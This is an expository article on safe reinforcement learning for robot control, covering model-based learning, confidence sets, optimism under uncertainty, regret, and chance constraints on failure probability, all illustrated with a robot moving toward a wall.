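# Safe learning as constrained optimisation: choosing a policy and a model while bounding the probability of failure

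## What is given and what is unknown when a controller learns on a real system?

In safe learning, a problem on the border between control engineering and machine learning, a controller has to steer a physical system, such as a drone or a robot arm, before anyone knows exactly how that system responds to commands. The only way to find out is to act and record what happens, but some outcomes can break the machine. Zhou, Zhang and Luo (2025), in *Computationally and Sample Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Adaptive Conformal Prediction*, express the task as one optimisation problem. They choose a rule of behaviour and a model of the system to minimise the expected cost while keeping the probability of failure under a stated bound. Their model is a version of one that Kakade, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020), in *Information Theoretic Regret Bounds for Online Nonlinear Control*,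 studied without safety constraints and credited to slightly earlier work by Mania, Jordan and Recht. Luo, Sun and Kapoor (2022), in *Sample-efficient Safe Learning for Online Nonlinear Control with Control Barrier Functions*, had already combined that model with a safety constraint.

In control theory, the state x is the list of numbers that describes the system at one moment; for a pendulum, it is the angle and the angular velocity. The control u is whatever the controller can set, such as a motor torque. A policy π is a rule that maps the current state to a control. Each step incurs a nonnegative cost c(x, u), which is small when the system does what its designer wants. An episode starts from a fixed state x₀ and lasts K steps, the horizon, after which the system returns to x₀. Training consists of T episodes. In the pendulum simulation of Zhou, Zhang and Luo, K is 150, each step lasts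 0.05 seconds, and T is 50, so the controller has a little over six minutes of simulated time to learn from.

Reinforcement learning covers methods that find a good policy from such trial runs. Model-free methods adjust the policy directly, while model-based methods use the recorded steps to fit a model of the dynamics, the law that turns the present state and control into the next state, and then plan with that model. In *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prefer model-based methods because they need fewer trials and because a planner can use the learned dynamics to enforce safety before the machine carries out a control.

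Reducing the number of trials matters because they take place on the machine itself. Controllers usually explore by trying controls at random, which eventually includes harmful ones, and a robot can suffer irreversible damage before it has learned anything useful. *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026) describes a software agent that planned an in-place turn for a mobile robot and swung the rear of the robot's base into a cabinet. On another robot, an unusual arm posture drove the elbow into a camera. In both cases the agent adopted a rule against the mistake after the collision, whereas safe learning requires such a rule beforehand.

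Building a tougher robot can reduce the problem. *The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-legged robot that learns to walk from scratch in about an hour of its own physical experience. The team designed it to withstand the wear of exploration and 3D-printed its torso and legs to make repairs easy. This is sensible for a laboratory robot whose components cost about $2,200, but less so for a vehicle that flies near people. Practising in a simulator also helps, but only with effects that the simulator includes, and Lupu and colleagues name overheating as one that is hard to model. Much of the research is still tested only in simulation, including *SafeExplorer* (2026), which uses a recovery controller to reduce falls in legged robots, and the method of Luo, Sun and Kapoor.

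*Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Berkenkamp, 2019) outlines how the flying vehicle should behave instead. The vehicle starts by hovering. With the data from hovering, it begins to fly slowly, always able to stop short of an obstacle, and it flies fast only once it has learned enough about its surroundings. To behave this way, a controller needs both a best guess at the dynamics and a measure of how wrong that guess could be.

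### Nominal model, residual and noise

Write xₖ for the state at step k and uₖ for the control. The dynamics model is

xₖ₊₁ = f̂(xₖ, uₖ) + Wφ(xₖ, uₖ) + εₖ.

The function f̂ is the nominal model, the part of the system's behaviour that engineers know beforehand, usually from physics. The term Wφ(x, u) is the residual dynamics, everything systematic that the nominal model leaves out. The vector φ contains P features, which are fixed functions of state and control that the designer picks in advance, often sines and cosines at various frequencies. W is a matrix of weights with one row for each of the n state coordinates and one column for each feature. The true weights, W*, are unknown. The last term, εₖ, is noise, a fresh random disturbance at every step. Luo, Sun and Kapoor assume it is Gaussian with mean zero and a known standard deviation.

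The residual can come from a wrong parameter in the physical model or from something outside the machine. For their pendulum, Luo and colleagues gave the learner a nominal model with mass and length both set to 1.8, when the true values were 1. For a wheeled robot, they left the wind out of the nominal model. A planner that knew the wind field reached its goal at a cost of about 118, while the same planner using only the nominal model had a cost of about 160. Not knowing W* therefore raised the cost by about 42, apart from any effect on safety.

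The model is nonlinear in the state, because the features can be any nonlinear functions. But it is linear in W, so learning reduces to linear regression. It also relies on the strong assumption that some W* exists for which W*φ(x, u) matches the real residual exactly. Kakade, Krishnamurthy and colleagues make the same assumption about the entire dynamics, since they use no nominal model.

### A robot and a wall

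The smallest case with all of these parts is a robot on a line. It stands x metres from a wall at 0 and moves by

x' = x + u + w + ε,

where x' is the next position, u the displacement that the controller commands, w a constant drift that nobody knows (a slightly tilted floor, say), and ε Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The nominal model is x + u. The only feature is the constant 1, so the matrix W shrinks to the single number w. The target is x = 0.3, and the cost of one step is (x' − 0.3)² + u², which penalises distance from the target and large moves. Failure means a position below 0. Since the target is just three noise standard deviations from the wall, a robot that does its task well spends its time close to failure.

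Suppose the robot has taken four steps. For each step, the observed position minus the nominal prediction, x' − x − u, equals w plus that step's noise. A step from 1.00 with u = −0.20 that ends at 0.92 gives a difference of 0.12. If the other three differences are −0.08, 0.05 and −0.09, the average is 0, which is the estimate of w. The noise is independent between steps and has a standard deviation of 0.1, so the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.1/√4 = 0.05. A 95% interval for w is therefore 0 ± 1.96 × 0.05, or about −0.1 to 0.1.

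The robot now has two reasons to be unsure of its next position. Noise contributes a standard deviation of 0.1 and will go on doing so however long the robot trains. Ignorance of w contributes 0.05, and after 100 steps that figure would be down to 0.01. Berkenkamp uses the standard names for the distinction: aleatoric uncertainty for the noise, epistemic uncertainty for what more data could remove. They enter the cost differently as well. The expected cost of a step is

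(x + u + w − 0.3)² + u² + 0.01.

The noise contributes only a constant, its variance of 0.01, which no control can lower. The drift is inside the squared term, so it affects which u is best.

Over several steps the balance between the two shifts. Noise is independent from step to step and partly cancels, whereas w pushes the same way every time. If the robot ran ten steps with controls chosen in advance, noise would spread its final position by 0.1 × √10, about 0.32, and ignorance of w by 10 × 0.05 = 0.5. After one step noise is the larger source of error; after ten it is the unknown drift. (A robot that observes its position at each step can correct for part of both.)

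### How data narrows W

With many features, the averaging becomes ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. For each observed step i, let φᵢ be the feature vector and rᵢ the residual, the observed next state minus the nominal prediction. The estimate W̄ is the matrix W that minimises

∑ᵢ ‖Wφᵢ − rᵢ‖² + λ‖W‖²,

where ‖W‖² in the penalty is the sum of the squared entries of W and λ is a small positive number. The penalty keeps the weights from chasing noise while data are few. The minimum has a closed form:

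Σ = λI + ∑ᵢ φᵢφᵢᵀ,  W̄ = (∑ᵢ rᵢφᵢᵀ) Σ⁻¹.

The matrix Σ is called the feature covariance matrix, a slightly misleading name because Σ grows as data arrive. It measures how much data the learner has in each direction of feature space, and the uncertainty about W scales with its inverse. For the robot, Σ is λ + 4, and when λ is close to zero, W̄ is approximately the average of the four residuals.

Since each rᵢ equals W*φᵢ + εᵢ, one can write the error of the estimate out exactly, as Luo and colleagues do:

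W̄ − W* = −λW*Σ⁻¹ + ∑ᵢ εᵢφᵢᵀΣ⁻¹.

The part with λ is the bias that the penalty introduces. To bound it one has to assume a ceiling C on the size of W*. The part with εᵢ is accumulated noise, which standard probability inequalities keep in check. Together they give a confidence set,

‖(W − W̄)Σ^(1/2)‖ ≤ β,

which contains W* with probability at least 1 − δ. Kakade and colleagues call it a ball, though its shape is an ellipse centred on W̄, short in directions where the data are rich and long where they are poor. For N observed steps, and features of length at most 1, the radius of Luo and colleagues is

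β = √λ·C + σ√(8n ln 5 + 8P ln(1 + N/λ) + 8 ln(1/δ)),

with σ the largest noise standard deviation. The radius grows only with the logarithm of N. Σ can grow in proportion to N, so in any direction that the data keep covering, the set closes in on W*.

For the robot, we can set C = 0.5, δ = 0.05 and λ = σ²/C² = 0.04, the value of λ that Luo and colleagues use for their performance guarantee. After four steps, the formula then puts w within about 0.48 of zero, which is barely better than the 0.5 assumed at the start and nearly five times as wide as the textbook interval of ±0.1. Some of the gap comes from loose constants in the proof, and the rest from a stronger guarantee. The textbook interval covers a single data set of a size fixed in advance, whereas a learner uses its error bars again after every episode, and its earlier conclusions have influenced which data it collected. Berkenkamp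 calls a model well calibrated when, with probability at least 1 − δ, its error bars hold for all inputs and after every round of data at once. Users seldom take the radius directly from the theory, and Luo and colleagues describe β for the initial data as a hyper-parameter, a number for the designer to set.

The elliptical shape affects safety in a way that the one-number robot is too simple to show. Let the drift depend on position, w = a + bx, so that there are two features, 1 and x. Suppose the robot has kept away from the wall and taken its four steps from 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 metres. The predicted drift at x has a standard deviation of σ√(φᵀΣ⁻¹φ), where φ = (1, x). With λ near zero, this is 0.05 at x = 1, as before, but 0.71 at the wall, so the 95% interval is ±0.1 at x = 1 and ±1.4 at the wall. The data determine the sum a + b quite well but leave a and b individually uncertain, because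 a change in one can largely offset a change in the other. Steps taken at a safe distance therefore provide little information about the drift near the wall, where a mistake would be dangerous, and no choice of estimator removes this difficulty. This is partly why Luo and colleagues assume initial data good enough to make every model in the starting set roughly right.

A Gaussian process needs no finite list of features. It is a probability distribution over functions, in which the values at any finite set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. A function called the kernel sets how strongly the values at two inputs correlate. Given data, the process yields a mean and a variance for every input, with a small variance near the observations and a large one far from them. Ridge regression with a Gaussian prior on W is a special case, and many common kernels amount to using infinitely many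 features. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses one Gaussian process for each state coordinate and updates them after every episode. Computation grows with the cube of the number of data points, which is too fast for a controller that must act in real time. Zhou, Zhang and Luo (2026) therefore return to the form Wφ(x, u), with quadrature Fourier features. These are sines and cosines at frequencies chosen so that the finite model stays close to the Gaussian process in both mean and variance. Random Fourier features, which draw the frequencies at random, are more common, but Zhou and colleagues warn that they usually understate the variance. This makes the intervals too narrow, which does more harm near a wall than making them too wide.

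## What does the optimisation problem say, and why does it minimise over the model?

Once the dynamics have the form f̂ + Wφ + ε, the whole task fits on one line. Zhou and colleagues write it, in slightly fuller notation, as

minimise J(π, W) over π ∈ Π and W, subject to Pr(cˢ(xₖ) ≥ 0) ≥ 1 − α,

where J is the expected cost of one episode:

J(π, W) = E[ ∑ₖ c(xₖ, uₖ) | π, x₀, W ], with k running from 0 to K − 1.

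E is the average over the noise, with the symbols behind the bar (the policy, the starting state and the model weights) held fixed. J(π, W) is therefore the cost that policy π would have in a world whose residual dynamics were Wφ. The expected cost on the real machine is J(π, W*), which nobody can compute in advance. Π is the set of policies the designer allows.

The constraint uses a safety function cˢ, which is unrelated to the cost c and is zero or positive exactly when the state is safe. For the robot and the wall, cˢ(x) = x. In one simulation by Zhou and colleagues, a mobile robot has to avoid a round obstacle of radius 0.6, and the safety function is the squared distance from the obstacle's centre minus 0.36. The maximum allowed probability of failure is α, which they set to 0.05 in that simulation, so the robot must be safe with probability at least 95%. The formula doesn't specify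 which model to use to compute that probability.

A requirement of this type is called a chance constraint. The survey *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) places it in the middle of three levels of safety. Methods at the lowest level only encourage the controller to respect a limit, while methods at the highest level guarantee the limit at every step. A chance constraint with α = 0 would give the same guarantee as the highest level, but Gaussian noise can be arbitrarily large, so α has to be positive here.

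The cost half of the problem goes back to Kakade and colleagues. They wanted the policy with the lowest J(π, W*). Since W* is unknown, their algorithm, Lower Confidence-based Continuous Control or LC³, solves a substitute problem at the start of each episode t:

(πₜ, Wₜ) = the pair with the lowest J(π, W) among all π ∈ Π and all W ∈ Ballₜ.

Ballₜ is the confidence set from the data so far. The learner runs πₜ for one episode, adds the new steps to the regression and computes the next set. This procedure does not address safety. Luo and colleagues kept the joint choice of policy and model but allowed only policies whose controls all satisfy a condition on a control barrier function. This is a function of the state, and the controller limits how fast it decreases so that the state never leaves the safe set. Zhou and colleagues then put the underlying requirement, a probability of being safe,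 into the problem itself and used the barrier function to meet it. Their formula no longer includes the restriction W ∈ Ballₜ, which makes it a very different problem if taken literally, although the confidence set reappears later in their description of the algorithm.

### What goes wrong without the restriction

For a single step of the robot from x = 1, the expected cost is (0.7 + u + w)² + u² + 0.01. If the optimiser can choose both the control u and the drift w freely, it assumes whatever drift makes the cost lowest, which is w = −0.7, and sets u = 0. Under this model, the floor carries the robot to its target without any control, and the predicted cost is 0.01, the lowest possible given the noise.

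That drift is 14 standard deviations from the estimate based on the four recorded steps. If the true drift is 0, the robot stands still at a cost of 0.50, while the best control, u = −0.35, would give a cost of 0.255. Further trials do not help, because the unrestricted problem does not use the data, so the optimiser would still choose a drift of −0.7 after a thousand episodes.

Restricting w to the 95% interval from −0.1 to 0.1 makes the answer sensible. For a given w, the best control is u = −(0.7 + w)/2, with a cost of (0.7 + w)²/2 + 0.01. Within the interval, the cost is lowest at w = −0.1, where u = −0.3 and the predicted cost is 0.19. The chance constraint has no effect here because the robot lands at least six noise standard deviations from the wall. If the average drift is still 0 after 100 steps, the interval is about ±0.02 and the control is −0.34. As the data narrow the interval,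 the answer approaches the best control for the true drift.

Zhou and colleagues fit the model before minimising over W, using ridge regression, which would return w = 0. Minimising over W then selects, from the models that the data have not ruled out, the one that gives the lowest objective value. This is the principle of optimism in the face of uncertainty. *Logarithmic Regret of Exploration in Average Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2025) states the principle in terms of reward: when a policy's value is uncertain, the learner assumes the highest value that is statistically plausible.

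There is more than one way to bring in the data. *Optimistic MLE* (2022) keeps every model whose log-likelihood, a measure of how well it explains the observations, is within a margin β of the best one. With β = 0 only the best fit remains, and the optimism is gone. *Maximize to Explore* (2023) uses no set at all, and subtracts from each model's predicted reward a penalty for fitting the data badly. For the robot, this amounts to minimising the cost plus η times the sum of squared prediction errors, and after N steps with an average drift of 0 it selects

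w = −0.7 / (1 + 2ηN).

With η = 0, w is again −0.7. With η = 0.75 and the four recorded steps, w is −0.1, the same as with the interval, and after 100 steps it is about −0.005. A large η makes the choice nearly the same as plain fitting.

### Why a favourable guess is useful

In control engineering, the usual alternative to choosing the most convenient model is certainty equivalence, which means estimating the parameters and then controlling the system as if the estimate were true. Campi and Kumar (1998), in *Adaptive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, point out that this separates estimation from control and makes both much simpler. It can also leave the learner stuck, for a reason that Mete, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Reinforcement Learning*, trace to work by Borkar and Varaiya in 1979 and by Kumar and Becker in 1982. The original argument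 was for a system with finitely many states and a long-run average reward, but it is easy to restate for costs.

Suppose the learner fits a model, follows the best policy for it, fits again, and eventually settles on a model W∞ and a policy π∞. From then on all its data come from π∞. A good fit then means only that W∞ predicts correctly what happens under π∞, and the model can be quite wrong about controls that the learner no longer tries. So the predicted and the true cost of π∞ agree. Writing π* for the best policy under the true dynamics, we have

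J(π∞, W∞) = J(π∞, W*) ≥ J(π*, W*).

The left side is the lowest cost attainable according to the fitted model, because π∞ is optimal for that model. It can be higher than the true lowest cost, but not lower. A learner can therefore get stuck only because its model overestimates the cost of some policy it has stopped trying.

Kumar and Becker corrected this one-sided error with a bias in the opposite direction. If the learner always selects a model whose lowest cost is at most J(π*, W*), the left side of the chain cannot exceed the right side, so all three costs are equal and π∞ is optimal. The bias has to be mild. In the version that Mete and colleagues describe, its weight grows without limit as data accumulate, but more slowly than the number of observations, so fit to the data still matters more than the bias wherever there is plenty of data. Later authors gave the idea other names. Campi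 and Kumar call it a cost-biased approach, Bittanti and Campi (2006) call it "Bet On the Best" in *Adaptive Control of Linear Time Invariant Systems*, and Shirani Faradonbeh, Tewari and Michailidis (2020) treat both as names for optimism in the face of uncertainty.

That argument concerns where the learner ends up. For a single episode there is a more direct one. As long as W* is in the confidence set, the pair (π*, W*) is one of the candidates in the joint minimisation, so the chosen pair cannot have a higher predicted cost: J(πₜ, Wₜ) ≤ J(π*, W*). Luo and colleagues obtain the same inequality with their safety condition, since π* satisfies that condition under the true model. It follows that

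J(πₜ, W*) − J(π*, W*) ≤ J(πₜ, W*) − J(πₜ, Wₜ).

On the left is the excess of the episode's expected cost over the best possible. On the right is the gap between what the policy really costs and what the optimistic model promised. Kakade and colleagues prove that this gap is at most

√(K·V) · √( E[ ∑ₖ min{ ‖(W* − Wₜ)φ(xₖ, uₖ)‖² / σ², 1 } ] ),

where V is the average of the squared total cost and the expectation runs over the states that πₜ visits on the real system. The sum adds up the model's prediction errors along the way, measured against the noise σ. So an episode can be much worse than the best one only if the model predicts badly in places where the machine actually goes, and those are the places where the machine is collecting data. Either the favourable model is right and the cost is low, or it is wrong and the trial produces the observations that correct it.

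The robot on the line illustrates the inequality. The optimistic model predicted a cost of 0.19. If the true drift is 0, the control −0.3 costs 0.26 on average, which is 0.07 more than predicted but only 0.005 more than the best control would cost. The robot would then land near 0.7 instead of the predicted 0.6, which is evidence against a drift of −0.1.

The argument for optimism about cost assumes that the learner survives the trial. A higher cost than expected can be averaged out over later episodes, but a collision may end the training. The argument therefore doesn't justify optimism about avoiding collisions.

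### Regret

An optimistic learner will sometimes pay for an experiment that fails, so the cost of one episode is a poor measure of how well it learns. The usual measure is regret, which Mete and colleagues credit to Lai and Robbins (1985). Over T episodes,

R_T = ∑ₜ ∑ₖ c(xₖᵗ, uₖᵗ) − T · J(π*, W*),

where xₖᵗ and uₖᵗ are the state and control at step k of episode t. The first term is everything the learner has paid, exploration included. The second is what the best policy would have paid on average had someone known the dynamics from the start. In the safe version of Luo and colleagues, π* is the best policy that meets their safety condition, so the learner is not charged for shortcuts that it was never allowed to take.

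Suppose a robot has a familiar route with a cost of 10 per episode and a side route it has never tried. The plausible models put the side route's cost between 6 and 18, with an average of 12, and one trial would reveal the true value. An optimistic learner compares the lowest plausible cost, 6, with 10 and tries the side route. If the true cost is 16, it loses 6 on that trial and returns to the familiar route for good. If the true cost is 7, it keeps using the side route and loses nothing. A learner that compares the average of 12 with 10 stays on the familiar route, so it gets no data about the side route and its estimate never changes. If the side route's true cost is 7, that learner misses a saving of 3 in every episode, or 150 over 50 episodes.

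If R_T grows more slowly than T, the average loss per episode tends to zero. Kakade and colleagues prove bounds of this kind for their algorithms, as do Luo and colleagues. If a learner is stuck on the wrong route, its regret grows in proportion to T, even though no single episode looks alarming.

Luo and colleagues observed something close to this in their wind-field simulation. After ten training episodes, their exploring learner reached the goal at a cost of about 119, close to the 118 of the planner that was given the true wind field. A version that always planned with the best-fitting weights needed about 152, because it settled early on a longer route and never found a strip of strong, steady wind that would have helped it along. If those gaps persisted, each further episode would add about 1 to the first learner's regret and about 34 to the second's. This is one simulated task, and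 the exploring learner drew its model at random from the posterior instead of solving the joint minimisation, so the comparison supports exploration in general more than it supports joint minimisation.

Regret measures only cost, so a learner could have low regret and still occasionally hit the wall. The problem therefore also needs a constraint on the probability of failure.

### Averages and worst cases

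One could also remove the unknown W from the objective by averaging over it, or by preparing for the worst. Averaging means minimising the expected value of J(π, W) over the posterior distribution of W. The worst-case version minimises, over policies, the largest J(π, W) in the confidence set. For one step of the robot from x = 1, the three objectives lead to these controls and expected costs:

| Objective | Control u | Cost if w = −0.1 | Cost if w = 0 | Cost if w = 0.1 |
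|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −0.30 | 0.190 | 0.260 | 0.350 |
| Average | −0.35 | 0.195 | 0.255 | 0.335 |
| Worst case | −0.40 | 0.210 | 0.260 | 0.330 |

When there is only one step to take, averaging is the reasonable choice and optimism has little advantage. The differences are small partly because this robot learns the same amount about w from every control. They become large when the learner has to go somewhere new to learn anything, as with the side route.

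Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause (2020), in *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning*, show this with a pendulum that earns a reward only when it is near upright. All the methods they tested learned to swing it up when there was no penalty for using the motor, but with a penalty, the averaging learner left it hanging. The swing fails under many of the plausible models, so its average reward is small, while the motor penalty is certain. The learner therefore does nothing and gathers no data that could change the calculation. The optimistic learner swung the pendulum up reliably, whether its model was a Gaussian process or a collection of neural networks. Kakade and colleagues found a similar contrast in a simulated maze, where PETS, a planner that accounted for model uncertainty but did not seek to explore, failed to reach the goal within 50 episodes.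 Their own learner, which again sampled its model, first reached the goal after 25 episodes on average at its best setting.

Averaging does not always fail. Curi and colleagues note that greedy planning is provably good enough when the dynamics are linear and the cost quadratic. It also did fine in the pendulum task when motor use was not penalised, because random movements then provided enough exploration. But it makes no deliberate attempt to learn, so it gains information only incidentally while pursuing the task.

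The worst-case objective gives up more of that in return for a firm ceiling on cost. In the table, the control −0.40 keeps the cost at or below 0.33 for any drift in the interval, a lower ceiling than either of the other controls achieves. But a pessimistic learner avoids untried actions, because their worst plausible outcomes are usually bad. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes an agent that is meant to behave this way. The agent considers the most probable models that together cover, say, 95% of its belief, and plans for the worst of them. It also defers to a mentor with some probability, so it need not rely on its own exploration for new experience. A robot that trains alone has no mentor to provide that experience. Being pessimistic about cost is also not the same as being cautious about safety. At x = 1, the drift that raises the robot's cost most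 pushes it away from its target. To counter that drift, the worst-case control drives the robot harder towards the wall than either of the other controls does.

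## What does a bound on the failure probability promise?

The constraint Pr(cˢ(xₖ) ≥ 0) ≥ 1 − α does not specify which model is used to compute the probability or what period it covers. Because it gives no range for k, it could limit the probability of failure at each step or over a whole episode. For the robot and the wall, the choice of model changes the computed risk of a single step by a factor of more than a hundred. Depending on the period, a robot that satisfies the constraint could touch the wall rarely or almost always.

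### The model behind the probability

Suppose the robot stands at x = 0.2 after its four recorded steps and the controller is considering u = 0. The next position is 0.2 + w + ε, and the robot fails if that number is negative. The risk depends on what the controller assumes about the drift w:

| Assumption about the drift | Probability of failure at the next step |
|---|---|
| Optimistic, w = +0.1 | 0.13% |
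| Average over the posterior | 3.7% |
| Least favourable, w = −0.1 | 15.9% |

With the optimistic drift, the robot should land at 0.3, three noise standard deviations from the wall. Averaging adds the uncertainty about w to the noise. The combined standard deviation is √(0.1² + 0.05²), about 0.112, so the expected position of 0.2 is 1.79 standard deviations from the wall. With the least favourable drift, the robot should land at 0.1, one noise standard deviation from the wall. If α is 5%, the robot is allowed to stand still under the first two assumptions but not under the third.

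The formula of Zhou and colleagues amounts to the optimistic calculation if one takes it literally and restricts W to the confidence set. It uses the same W in the cost and the constraint. At x = 0.2, the joint minimisation selects u = 0 and w = +0.1, because that drift carries the robot to its target without any control input. The safety check would then use the drift that the optimiser picked for its low cost. If the true drift is −0.1, the robot hits the wall about one time in six.

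Since the case for optimism about cost does not extend to collisions, the cost and the constraint need different models:

minimise J(π, W) over π ∈ Π and W ∈ Ballₜ,
subject to Pr(cˢ(xₖ) ≥ 0 | π, W′) ≥ 1 − α for every W′ ∈ Ballₜ.

The safety half of this already exists. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Confidence-Based Filters* (Curi, Lederer and colleagues, 2022) starts from a confidence set of models. Its filter allows a control only if a backup policy could then take over and keep the expected safety cost below a limit, even under the worst model in the set.

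For the robot at 0.2, the cautious check requires 0.2 + u − 0.1 to be at least 1.645 noise standard deviations, or 0.164, so u must be at least 0.065. This raises the optimist's predicted cost from 0.010 to 0.014, a small increase here. But if the true drift is 0, the best control is u = 0.05, which has a true failure probability of only 0.6%. The cautious check excludes it because that probability would be 6.7% under w = −0.1. The regret argument for optimism needed the pair (π*, W*) to be among the candidates, and a safety check over the whole confidence set may exclude π* until the data have narrowed the set. After 100 steps the set has narrowed to ±0.02, and u = 0.05 passes easily. In a region that the robot avoids, however, the set may never narrow enough.

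Someone who trusts the posterior can reasonably object that the worst case is too strict, since a drift of −0.1 is improbable and 3.7% is the correct probability given everything the robot has recorded. Zhou and colleagues seem to favour this view, because they attribute the uncertainty in their safety condition to the learned model as well as to the noise. But the 3.7% is an average over floors with very different risks. The control u = 0 exceeds the 5% limit whenever w is below −0.036, which has a posterior probability of about 24%. If a factory put many such robots on different floors, 3.7% of them would fail at the next step, mostly those on unfavourable floors. A single robot stays on one floor, so a bad drift would affect it at every later step.

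The cautious reading also has a weakness, because it depends heavily on the size of the set. With the ±0.48 interval that the theoretical radius gave after four steps, standing still has a worst-case failure probability of 99.7%, and the robot would have to move at least 0.44 away from the wall. If the set is too small, the collisions return. Even a well-chosen set can miss W*. If it contains W* with probability at least 1 − δ, the overall failure probability is at most α + δ, which is 10% for a 95% interval with α = 5%.

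Luo and colleagues apply the safety condition to any one model in the starting set, so they don't have to search for the worst one. They assume that every model in the set predicts almost correctly, with an error of order ε. Under this assumption, they prove that, with high probability, the safety function stays above a small negative number proportional to ε, so the state may go slightly past the boundary. This is sensible when the models in the starting set are close together, but in the robot's interval of ±0.1, two models can disagree by 0.2 metres per step, which is the entire distance to the wall.

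### One step or the whole run

Even if W* is known, noise can still cause failure, and a bound on the probability of failure has to specify the period it covers. Zhou and colleagues constrain each control so that the probability of failure at the next step is at most α. In their simulation of a mobile robot, α is 0.05 and an episode lasts three seconds, divided into 300 steps. A controller whose probability of failure is 0.05 at every step has an average of 300 × 0.05 = 15 unsafe steps per episode. If the steps were independent, the probability of an episode with no unsafe step would be 0.95³⁰⁰, about 2 in 10 million.

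The steps of a real trajectory are not independent, because a robot near an obstacle at one step is usually still near it at the next. This widens the range of possibilities. At one extreme, 5% of episodes are unsafe from beginning to end and the other 95% have no violation at all. At the other, every episode has exactly 15 unsafe steps, at times that vary so evenly that no particular step is unsafe in more than 5% of episodes. Both satisfy the per-step limit. The limit therefore permits a robot that hits something in every episode. (The simulated robot did much better than that, so its safety has to come from something other than the formula.)

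A joint chance constraint covers the trajectory as a whole:

Pr(cˢ(xₖ) ≥ 0 for all k = 1, …, K) ≥ 1 − α.

Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, consider this the more meaningful definition of safety for a task of fixed length. Per-step limits are still so common, they explain, because many controllers run indefinitely and a joint constraint needs a finite horizon. Under mild assumptions, the probability of staying safe forever is zero. Gaussian noise, for instance, will eventually push a state out of any bounded region.

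The usual way to enforce the joint constraint is with Boole's inequality, also known as the union bound. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so it is enough to keep the failure probability of each step below α/K. For K = 300 and α = 0.05, that limit is 1 in 6,000.

Suppose the robot knows its drift and chooses each control to land, on average, at a fixed distance from the wall. With a limit of 5% per step, that distance must be at least 1.645 noise standard deviations, or 0.16 metres. With the joint limit, which allows 1 in 6,000 per step, it must be at least 3.59 standard deviations, or 0.36 metres. The target is 0.3 metres from the wall, so a controller with the per-step limit is allowed to keep the robot there, but one with the joint limit is not. The stricter limit is justified because landing at 0.3 metres on average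 has a failure probability of 0.135% per step, which over 300 steps adds up to a collision in one episode out of three.

The margin grows slowly as the requirement gets stricter, because the tails of a Gaussian fall off so fast. The joint constraint above covers only one of the many episodes in training. If each of 50 episodes may fail with a probability of 5%, the average number of failed episodes is 2.5, and the chance that none fails is about 8% if the episodes are independent. To limit the failure probability of the entire training to 5%, one would divide that 5% by 15,000 steps instead of 300. The robot's margin would then rise from 0.36 to 0.45 metres. This moderate increase gives a much stronger guarantee, provided that the noise is Gaussian that far out in its tails.

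Luo and colleagues do bound the probability of failure over a whole episode. Their proof applies the union bound to all steps and all state coordinates, which would make the noise allowance in their barrier condition 0.42 metres for this robot. Zhou and colleagues build on this work with a similar-looking formula and a failure probability of similar size, but their formula gives a weaker guarantee in this respect.

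How overcautious the union bound is depends on how failures cluster across time steps. When the robot aims afresh at every step, its errors are independent, and the exact margin for a joint failure probability of 5% is less than a millimetre smaller than the one from the union bound. If instead one disturbance lasted through the entire episode, so that either all steps failed or none did, a margin of 0.16 metres would be enough, but the union bound would still give 0.36 metres. Finer time steps widen this gap, because recording the same movement twice as often roughly doubles the sum of the step probabilities without making the movement more dangerous.

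The alternative of multiplying the step probabilities as if they were independent can overstate or understate the risk of a path, according to *Upper and Lower Bounds for End-to-End Risks in Stochastic Robot Navigation* (2021). In *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty*, Janson, Schmerling and Pavone (2015) found that both approximations can be wrong by large multiples even in simple examples. If the risk is overestimated, a planner may take a long detour or find no acceptable path where one exists.

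Part of the excess comes from dividing the allowance equally. If the robot spends 290 of its 300 steps far from the wall, those steps hardly need any allowance, and the ten dangerous ones could have 0.5% each. The margin for them would fall from 0.36 to 0.26 metres. *Fast-reactive probabilistic motion planning for high-dimensional robots* (2020) uses this kind of reallocation. Having several obstacles makes each share smaller. With m obstacles and H steps, an equal split leaves only α/(mH) for each obstacle at each step. *CC-VPSTO* (2024) points this out and presents a motion planner that avoids the union bound.

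Choosing the whole episode as the period and the whole confidence set as the source of models turns the constraint into

Pr(cˢ(xₖ) ≥ 0 for all k = 1, …, K | π, W′) ≥ 1 − α for every W′ ∈ Ballₜ.

After four steps, the robot's predicted position must therefore be at least 0.1 + 0.36 = 0.46 metres from the wall, where 0.1 covers the unknown drift and 0.36 the noise. The drift is the same at every step, so the 0.1 doesn't grow with the length of the episode. More data will shrink the 0.1 but leave the 0.36 unchanged.

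### Seven ways to write the constraint

Much of the research on safe learning uses neither of these probability limits. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe the field in terms of the constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, probabilities for the next state given the present state and action, and a reward or cost for each step. The constrained version adds a safety requirement that a policy must meet. Often the requirement concerns a safety cost, a second cost that measures harm and is separate from the cost of the task. The survey distinguishes seven common requirements, with a threshold ξ that the designer sets:

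| Formulation | What the policy must achieve |
|---|---|
| Expected cumulative cost | The total safety cost of an episode is at most ξ on average |
| State constraint | The number of unsafe steps in an episode is at most ξ on average |
| Joint chance constraint | The probability that an episode has any unsafe step is at most ξ |
| Expected cost per step | At each step k, the safety cost is at most ξₖ on average |
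| Almost-sure cumulative cost | The total safety cost is at most ξ with probability 1 |
| Almost-sure cost per step, fixed limit | At each step, the safety cost is at most ξ with probability 1 |
| Almost-sure cost per step, changing limit | As above, with a limit that may vary, like a speed limit along a road |

A bound on the expected cumulative cost is among the most popular safety constraints. This expected cost has the same form as the objective, so one can add the safety cost to the task cost with a weight λ and treat the sum as an ordinary cost. Many learning algorithms for neural-network policies build on this method.

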